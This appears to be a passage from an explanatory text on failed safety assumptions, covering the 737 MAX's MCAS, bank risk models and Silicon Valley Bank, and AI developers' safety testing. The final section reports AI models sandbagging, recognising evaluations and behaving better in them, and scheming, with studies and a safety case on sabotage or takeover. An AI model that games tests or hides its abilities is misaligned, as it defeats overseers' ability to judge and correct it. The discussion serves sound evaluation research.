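On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, including the cutout switches. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Some airlines asked Boeing about MCAS, and Boeing described it in a message to airlines a week and a half after the crash.

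In December, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was would lead to up to 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. According to Aviation Week, Boeing and the FAA thought the risk was too low to justify anything beyond the November directive. The FAA also said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

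The estimate covered the whole life of the fleet, so it did not imply that another crash was imminent. If, for example, the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes were spread evenly, there would be one every two years. The chance of a crash in any five-month period would then be about one in five. It should have been lower in 2018, because Boeing had not yet delivered most of the fleet. Even so, this was a large risk to take with a known fault when the alternative was to ground the aircraft temporarily.

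The temporary measure gave pilots better information, which may have helped the Ethiopian crew think of the cutout switches. But it still depended on the assumption that had just failed, that pilots would pick the right procedure amid several alarms and carry it out in time. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

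The FAA replied to Aviation Week that it had "acted immediately following the first accident, based on all the information available", and pointed out that the directive had emphasised the correct procedure.

### A compliant aircraft

In January 2019, between the two crashes, an FAA office began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. Its draft report found gaps in what Boeing had told the FAA but no failure to comply with the rules. The House committee, which read the draft, said it also implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. FAA managers were reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and the agency never finished it.

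Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself was "fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review argued more generally that, as systems grow more complex, rules can't cover every situation, so an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

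Because the MAX was an update of an older 737, one rule required Boeing to show compliance mainly for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. This left a gap for the angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had not changed and whose operation MCAS did not affect. But MCAS depended on them, so a sensor fault that had been a smaller problem on the older 737 could now move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers examine the parts that affect a change as well as the parts the change affects. It also found that some Boeing engineers concentrated on meeting individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

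Compliance was less clear than these statements suggest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the documents on MCAS so fragmented that it was difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. It asked the FAA to look again at compliance with three rules, including the one on demonstrating stalls. More than 80% of the fleet also did not match the approved design, because a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which was supposed to be standard, did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

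### Error, secrecy, pressure and delegation

The false assumption about pilots explains only part of the failure. The inquiries also found that Boeing withheld information, that money influenced its decisions, and that the FAA delegated much of its work to Boeing employees. Each of these findings helps explain a different part.

The best evidence of honest error is the 2016 email in which an engineer claimed that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty, which makes little sense unless the engineer believed it. The assumptions about pilots also predated any worry about selling the MAX, since Boeing used them on all its models and the FAA's guidance allowed them. Teal's account suggests that the person who approved the redesign did not know enough about MCAS to see the danger, although others at Boeing did.

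Boeing also kept evidence from the FAA, which honest error does not explain. At least four Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew about the slow response in 2012, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sharing the documents containing the result, and explained that no rule required it to share them. The committee agreed that there was no such rule but called the withholding "inexcusable".

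The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual also did not know that the redesign had made MCAS more powerful. Boeing asked for the removal in March 2016, hours after its managers approved the redesign. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Commercial pressure helps to explain why Boeing played MCAS down. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a training requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest used all its options. According to the minutes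 of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

These incentives gave Boeing a strong reason not to question the four-second figure, though they do not explain where it came from. If Boeing had concluded that pilots might respond too slowly, it would have had to redesign MCAS or consider more training, and more training could have broken its promise to airlines. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing still maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were valid and that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge or flight safety.

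The evidence on delegation is more mixed. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that delegation is common around the world and does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Some engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing also had limited experience with important technical parts of the aircraft.

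Even if Boeing had disclosed everything, the guidance would still have let the FAA assume a prompt response, so disclosure might not have been enough. But FAA specialists would have seen a 10-second response, a more powerful system and a single sensor together, and at least one of them would probably have questioned the grade. The false premise made the design look acceptable, and Boeing's secrecy removed one of the best chances to correct it. The MAX is therefore a much less clear case of sound procedure than the 787's battery, and the wider dispute over whether such failures are just bad practice matters more here.

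### What changed afterwards

Experts had noticed the weakness long before the MAX. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design, and said the existing ways of judging it were not "very satisfactory". In 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off whenever they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking such assumptions and require manufacturers to use them.

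In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. Manufacturers would also have to update these assessments after later significant changes and give the FAA the data and assumptions used in them. In August 2024, the FAA amended its regulations to standardise safety assessments of aircraft systems, including flight controls.

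The Act's wording addresses several of the failures on the MAX but does not specify how to determine a realistic response time. A manufacturer could take a figure from past experience or expert judgement. To test the assumption directly, it would have to put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and present the whole failure, with all its alerts, without telling them beforehand what would go wrong.

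## How did risk models mislead banks and their supervisors?

Most trading days are ordinary and don't test the assumptions that ruin banks, which are about the rare days when prices move violently, borrowers default together or depositors all want their money back. A bank can therefore miss a false assumption even though it can compare its predictions with its results after every trading day, a check that Boeing couldn't easily make on its assumption about pilots. Banks estimate losses on the rare days with risk models, which are formulas that turn past data into estimates of future loss. A risk model is only one part of a bank's system model, which also includes the belief that the future will resemble the data.

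### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on a given share of days, often 99%. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. One way to calculate VaR is to assume that daily gains and losses follow the bell curve, estimate their standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical daily move) from recent prices, and multiply by 2.33. Another is to apply the price changes of the past few hundred days to the bank's current holdings. Both methods give a low VaR when markets have been calm for a long time.

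A 99% VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses could be on the worst 1% of days. A trader who collects a small premium on most days and pays out an enormous sum one day in 200 has no value at risk at that level, because he makes money on 99.5% of days.

Managers liked having a single number that covered shares, bonds and currencies. J.P. Morgan published its method for calculating value at risk (VaR) in 1994. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let banks use their own VaR figures to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money) they had to hold to absorb trading losses. Banks multiplied their ten-day 99% VaR by at least three, partly to allow for errors in the risk model.

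Banks also had to count the days in the past year on which losses had exceeded VaR. A bank passed if there were four or fewer such days out of 250, and regulators presumed that its risk model was faulty if there were ten or more. The test had limited power to detect faulty models. A bank whose losses exceeded its VaR on 2% of days instead of 1% would still have had a 44% chance of passing, assuming the days were independent. The test also ignored how far losses exceeded VaR.

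### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A commentator wrote that such events were supposed to happen once in 100,000 years.

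Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* how rare a 25-standard-deviation event actually is under the bell curve, assuming 250 trading days a year.

| Size of loss in standard deviations | How often the bell curve predicts a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
| 2 | One day in 44 |
| 3 | One day in 741 |
| 5 | One day in about 14,000 years |
| 25 | One day in about 10^135 years |

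A single 25-standard-deviation loss gives overwhelming reason to doubt the risk model. Suppose that before August 2007 an analyst put the chance that the bell curve was wrong at one in a billion, and thought that even if it was wrong, a 25-standard-deviation day had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring. By Bayes' rule, after one such day the odds that the bell curve was wrong would be more than 10^124 to 1. Calling the loss bad luck assumes that the model is right, despite this evidence.

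*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a ten-standard-deviation event and thought this cleared them of incompetence. The book compares them to someone who measures a table with an unreliable ruler and learns more about the ruler than the table.

Real losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are much more common than the bell curve allows. Dowd and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but dismiss it too quickly, arguing that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would leave the event practically impossible. Under one common fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a 25-standard-deviation loss should come about once in 74,000 trading days, or roughly every three centuries. Several in a row would still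 be extremely improbable unless violent days cluster together, as they tend to do in markets. Fat tails and clustering explain how the bell curve was wrong, but they don't justify a risk model that relied on it. Viniar said that the experience made him reassess how big extreme moves could be.

### Loans that default together

Many of the losses of 2007 and 2008 came from securities whose risk depended on how often borrowers would default together. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford describe how banks pooled loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool, known as tranches, ranked by priority of repayment. Many of these claims seemed far safer than the average asset in the pool, and rating agencies certified most of them as virtually free of risk.

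In their simplest example, a pool holds two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior claim loses if either bond defaults, while the senior claim loses only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of loss. If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance and is no safer than either bond. In between, the chance is 0.01 + 0.09 × c, where c is the correlation between the two defaults.

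| Correlation between defaults | Chance that the senior claim loses | Chance that the junior claim loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two chances always add up to 20%, because pooling moves risk from one investor to another without removing any. An analyst could get the 10% exactly right for each bond and still underestimate the senior claim's risk by a factor of ten, and more research on either bond alone would not reveal the mistake.

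Banks then pooled these claims and sold claims on the pools. Waldmann's *Find the Mistake* discusses an example from Robert Pozen's *Too Big to Save*, which draws on a paper by Coval and colleagues. A pool contains 100 mortgages, each with an independent 5% chance of default. The tenth claim in line loses only if at least ten mortgages default, which has a 2.82% chance of happening. Suppose someone collects 100 of these tenth claims, each from a separate pool, and ranks claims on them in the same way. The tenth claim on this new pool has only about a 0.05% chance of loss.

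These figures are very sensitive to the assumed 5% default rate. If each mortgage has a 6% chance of default instead, the tenth claim on an original pool has a 7.75% chance of loss, and the tenth claim on the second-layer pool has a 24.7% chance. An error of one percentage point in the default rate therefore makes the second-layer risk about 450 times the original estimate. The example also assumes that defaults are independent, which favors the issuers. Coval and colleagues ran simulations that allowed for correlation and found that modest errors in the assumed default rates or correlations affected claims on ordinary bonds, and affected claims built from other claims much more.

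Credit ratings measured how likely a loss was, but not whether it would come when investors could least afford it. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) found that many structured securities behaved like catastrophe bonds, defaulting only in severe economic conditions, yet paid investors far less than other investments with similar risks.

### When a rule spreads the error

Regulators made these risk models more influential by basing capital requirements on them. A 2001 American rule let banks hold only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of securities in the top two rating grades, compared with $4 for ordinary home loans. A bank that doubted the ratings could hold extra capital, but it would look less profitable than its competitors.

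A supervisor who compares banks naturally worries about the one whose estimates look odd. If all the banks use similar data and methods that the same regulator has approved, their estimates will be close together, and a shared error will look like independent confirmation, as with the four approvals that rested on one premise. The 2020 book on fat tails reports that at least sixty people with doctorates in finance, using identical methods of managing risk, lost heavily in 1998 on trades like those of Long-Term Capital Management.

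Banks that share a risk model can also make it less accurate. When prices fall sharply, their value-at-risk figures rise together and they all have reason to sell, which pushes prices down further. Each bank's calculation treats price moves as if they came from outside the banking system, so it doesn't predict the losses that the banks' own selling can cause.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and its holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as clients deposited the money they had raised. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so clients could lose money if the bank failed. SVB had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

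Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to hold them until they mature. SVB recorded 78% of its securities this way, roughly $90 billion worth. On average, each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have cut the market value of those bonds by about 6%, or more than $5 billion, but the balance sheet would have shown no change. SVB's main capital ratio was 12%, better than the 10% average for its peers.

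SVB measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. One was the effect of rate changes on its interest income over the next year. The bank projected that higher rates would raise this income because loans would earn more while depositors kept accepting little or no interest. The other was economic value of equity (EVE), the present value of the bank's assets minus the present value of what it owes. EVE covers a longer period, and SVB had exceeded its own EVE limits on and off since 2017.

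Economic value of equity (EVE) depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will keep their money there. When interest rates rise, a low-interest deposit that stays for years becomes more valuable to the bank, so it offsets losses on bonds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has $100 of assets, $90 of deposits and $10 of equity, and that a one-point rise in rates cuts the value of its assets by 5%, or $5.

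| How long the bank assumes deposits last | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | $3.60 | $1.40, or 14% |
| Three years | $2.70 | $2.30, or 23% |
| Depositors can leave at once | None | $5.00, or 50% |

If the bank's limit were 20%, it could return to compliance by assuming that deposits would stay for four years instead of three. SVB made this kind of change in April 2022, based on a deposit study by a consultant and its own staff. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the holding company) calls the change poorly supported, since the bank had little history for its many new deposits and rising rates tend to make depositors move their money sooner. The bank still held the same bonds, and it had started removing hedges against rising rates because it was more worried about losing income if rates fell.

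The bank's estimate of how fast depositors might leave had similar problems. In November 2021, supervisors criticised its stress test for relying on benchmarks from banks that were not comparable. SVB built a new test and began failing it in July 2022. By August 31, it was roughly $18 billion short of what it needed to survive 30 days of stress. In October, management changed two assumptions, which reduced the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish management's intent but considered this an inappropriate way to restore compliance.

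On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and plans to raise capital. Clients withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on March 10, when regulators closed it. SVB's stress test had assumed that much of the outflow would come after the first month. A worst-case analysis added $27 billion to outflows in the first 30 days. A stricter test would have given the bank a strong reason to raise cash sooner, but even that worst case was far milder than the two-day run.

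### What the supervisors saw

Federal Reserve staff knew about many of these problems. The table draws on several chapters of the Fed's review, including *Additional Topics*.

| Date | What staff saw | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Annual examinations showed breaches of the EVE limit | Gave written advisories or spoken observations, but no formal findings |
| April 2022 | SVB presented its own list of fundamental gaps in managing interest-rate risk | Recorded no concerns and left the year's plan unchanged |
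| June 2022 | An internal report listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital | The review could not tell how such reports affected supervision |
| August and September 2022 | The stress test showed large shortfalls | Treated the 30-day shortfall as "operational" |
| November 2022 | Interest income fell when SVB's risk model had predicted a rise | Issued a formal finding and planned a downgrade, which they had not sent when the bank failed |

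Supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed, about three times as many as its peers had, but only one concerned its modelling of interest-rate risk. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* adds that examiners used a measure of "core deposits" that made SVB's funding look stable, although its large, uninsured accounts proved volatile. They had rated its liquidity "Strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. That rating justified lighter examinations, which made mistakes in the rating harder to find. The low severity grade for MCAS on the 737 MAX likewise justified lighter scrutiny, which made the mistake in the grade harder to find.

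Because interest-rate risk was rated satisfactory, one examiner typically covered it, the investment portfolio and sometimes other subjects in two or three weeks. The team discussed a dedicated examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of such banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019.

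The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review warns that the reviewers had hindsight and worked for only about six weeks. They were also judging their own institution, though none had directly supervised SVB. Their severe criticism of their colleagues suggests that they weren't protecting them. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also concluded that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates.

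### Effective challenge

US regulators had already addressed several of these faults in guidance on risk models that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. They asked banks to check whether a model's design and assumptions suit its purpose and are supported by evidence (conceptual soundness), and to compare its predictions with results (outcomes analysis). The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. These people need the competence to find faults, incentives to look for them, and enough influence that managers will act on what they find.

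SVB fell short on most of this. It didn't test its interest-rate predictions against past results. Its financial risk group worked with the business more than it challenged it. Internal auditors had reported wrong data and weak governance in the rate models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get these problems fixed.

Outcomes analysis eventually exposed the flaws in SVB's income model, but only after rates had risen and the bank had already taken the risk. Before 2022, years of low rates had produced few results that could contradict the model, just as calm markets make VaR tests easy to pass. In such periods, reviewers have to rely mostly on judging whether a model is conceptually sound. In April 2022, a reviewer could have asked, without any new data, why deposits would stay longer when better returns were becoming available elsewhere.

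On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance keeps conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis but is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. The guidance is not enforceable, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

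The SVB case raises doubts about that last change, because examiners noticed faults in the bank's rate-risk management but only issued advisories about them. Supervisors still have general legal powers over unsafe banking, though, and a bank may follow good advice without being forced to. According to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026), insurers and asset managers also adopted the 2011 document because it was the most concrete one available.

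There is little direct evidence that the guidance prevents losses. It applied to many banks at once, so there is no obvious comparison group, and losses prevented by a good challenge are hard to detect. SVB's failure is weak evidence against the guidance because the bank had not followed it. The case does suggest that publishing the guidance achieves little unless examiners insist that banks follow it.

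### Were the risk models just an excuse?

Many people believe that greed drove these losses and the risk models were only an excuse. There is plenty of evidence for this view at SVB. Executives' bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder returns, with little or no link to risk management. The Federal Reserve concluded that this pay structure "encouraged excessive risk taking". The committee that set pay knew about weaknesses in risk management but did not cut bonuses because it feared that executives would leave.

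The direction of the changes is also suspicious. SVB revised its deposit assumptions after breaching a limit and its stress-test assumptions after failing the test. Both revisions reduced the reported risk, though honest revisions could also have increased it. Bloomberg Law reports that SVB also removed the EVE measure, which it had disclosed for a decade, from the annual report it published 14 days before it failed.

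People outside SVB were reassured too, and the bank's bonuses don't explain why. Examiners earned nothing from its profits, yet they treated its strong performance as making up for its weak risk management. Of the 24 stock analysts covering the bank on March 1, 2023, only one recommended selling. Credit-rating agencies also kept their ratings stable, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the firms they rate pay them. Some investors bet against the shares from April 2022 onwards, which shows that public information was enough to raise doubts.

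The Federal Reserve found that supervisory staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. As with the engineers before the two shuttle accidents, the people who were worried had to prove their case. In late 2021 the new team considered a downgrade but put it off, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier.

Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) tested whether insiders foresaw the 2008 crisis by examining the personal home purchases and sales of managers who worked on mortgage securities. If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold or at least been cautious. On average they did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing. This is good evidence that their confidence in housing was sincere, though people may not closely examine a belief they are well paid to hold.

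Incentives led SVB's managers to prefer the comfortable assumption and made it hard for people inside the bank to challenge it. The false assumption also let the bank report acceptable figures to people who did not share in the bonuses. Fixing only the pay would have left that assumption in place. In August 2022, SVB's board proposed adding risk measures to executives' performance reviews and bonuses. If those measures had come from the same deposit model and stress test, managers would have had another reason to adjust the assumptions.

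## What do AI developers' safety procedures assume about the systems they test?

AI developers decide how to release an AI model much as regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold. A measurement puts the model in a category, and the category determines the safeguards. As at SVB, the company that gains from a favourable result usually does the measuring.

An AI developer first publishes a safety framework, which names the dangers it will watch for and sets a threshold for each. Its staff then evaluate the AI model and judge whether it has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds the required safeguards before releasing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes these steps for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the first threshold, meaningful help for someone with basic technical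 training in making a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic then released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser restrictions.

A safe release under this procedure depends on at least four premises.

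| Step | Premise | How a pass could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff list the dangers to test for | The listed routes to harm are complete | Harm comes by a route that nobody tested |
| Testers measure what the AI model can do | Testing draws out its full ability | It can do more than it did for the testers |
| Testers observe how it behaves | It behaves in tests as it does in use | It recognises the test and behaves differently |
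| The developer releases it | The tested version is the one people use | Further training, new tools or wider access change the risk |

Someone also has to decide what result counts as a failure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and gave eight of them 10% or less for setting measurable thresholds. Most frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful.

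In biological tests of the AI model Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used it on difficult research tasks, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Until a developer says which results would fail, nobody can estimate how likely its test is to detect a model that has crossed the threshold.

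### Drawing out full ability

Elicitation is testers' term for getting an AI model to show everything it can do. A model passes a test of dangerous ability if it fails the task. It may fail because it lacks the ability, but also because the instructions were poor, the software around it was clumsy or the testers ran out of time. Careless testing therefore makes an AI model look safer.

In the trial of Mythos 5.2, the teams reported significant operational problems that came from particular products and tools, and not necessarily from the AI model. If the products and tools were the cause, better software might have raised the scores with the same model.

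An AI model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report warns that this could happen with or without a person's instructions, for example to improve the model's chance of release.

Developers differ widely in how well they explain their methods for eliciting an AI model's abilities during testing. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five other developers 0%. But even an excellent description can't show how much ability the testers missed. To find out, a developer would have to compare its test results with what skilled users later achieved with the same model.

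### Behaving in tests as in use

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether the model will ignore a warning or hide a mistake, because those tests work only if the model would do the same thing in real use.

Evaluation awareness has been growing. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training continued. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

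The best comparison with real use comes from OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six AI models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' reasoning described the case as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and, wrongly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

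Surprisingly, all six AI models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning identified the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

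In this case the error was on the safe side, because the test made the AI models look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, discussing the same study, adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But to set a safety threshold, a developer has to know how often a model will misbehave, and the test's estimates of that were off by up to 37 points.

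A smaller experiment found an error in the more dangerous direction, where a test can make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often an AI model took a forbidden shortcut in a task that tempted it to. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

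If the result held up, tests would be much less likely to catch a dangerous AI model that recognises them. Suppose that a dangerous model takes the shortcut in 34% of runs, a safe one never does, and the runs are independent. A tester who watches ten runs would then catch the dangerous model 98% of the time, and ten clean runs would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by about 64. If the dangerous model recognises the test and its rate falls to 7%, the tester would catch it only 52% of the time, and ten clean runs would halve the odds. The tester would need about 57 runs to get back to 98%. If recognition reduced the rate to zero, the tester could not catch the model with any number of runs.

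Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in an AI model's internal activity as well as in what it writes. An investigator uses tools that read this activity to review transcripts of an automated audit, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and acted on that. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

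That objection is fair, because the effect of a 43% recognition rate depends on which scenarios the AI model recognises. If recognition were random, the other 57% of transcripts would still reveal most dangerous tendencies, and testers could compensate by running more scenarios. But a model is probably more likely to recognise a scenario that offers an obvious chance to misbehave. The test would then fail most often in the scenarios that could expose a danger, and running more of them would help much less.

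Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to tell whether a safety measure has worked. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, report on training meant to stop AI models from withholding or distorting information. In tests, the rate of these covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models' better recognition of tests may have contributed to the drop. If so, the training may have improved the models less than the figures suggest, and the tests have also become weaker.

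Testers could at least measure how recognisable their tests are as tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for this, developed with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Like specimens with known cracks for bridge inspectors, the tool is a way to check an instrument before relying on its readings.

### The version people use

Differences between the tested and released versions can make a test stricter. Anthropic ran its weapons evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions than the version most people use. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that, according to thezvi, was stronger at AI research than the released version. If a stronger or less restricted version stays below an ability threshold, the released version should too. The same inference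 doesn't hold for behaviour, because a model that is worse at research isn't necessarily better at respecting warnings.

An AI system can change after release in ways its developer did not test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers in older industries can usually validate a design and then leave it alone until the next change or certification. An AI model's risks shift when someone trains it further, connects it to new tools or uses it for a new purpose. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control the updates or even hear about them. Boeing had a similar problem when it made MCAS more powerful without repeating its analysis of component failures, although Boeing made that change itself.

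Regular retesting would limit the damage. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for committing to a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less.

### The list of dangers

Most of the frameworks cover between two and four kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. All twelve developers scored 10% or less for having a process to find dangers not already on their lists. Even a long list can miss dangers, as the risk assessment for Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer showed. Lee and colleagues argue that AI developers are in a worse position than older industries. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can work through how each part might fail, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it.

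A list can also include the right danger but the wrong way to measure it. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that tests often count refusals of single requests. An AI model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, even though a person in distress may need sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic recommended judging whole conversations instead.

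### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an unusually clear argument about routes to harm. It was a safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it concerned scheming, in which an AI model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Outside reviewers examined it in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In outline, the argument runs:

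1. To cause severe harm, an AI model with the wrong goals would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Evaluations show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it had the wrong goals.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the evaluations test only the second. However well DeepMind's staff tested Gemini's stealth, the results would not have shown them that harm can happen without it.

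DeepMind argued by analogy that an AI model would need stealth to sabotage or take over the company. It reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from doing so, and that a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. In the safety case, DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph and no worked examples. DeepMind also claimed that the model would need situational awareness, but the reviewers thought the sources it cited established only that situational awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees.

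The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm without stealth and offered two:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

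Nobody at either company was hiding anything. Each had a channel through which one bad change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary controls failed to stop that change.

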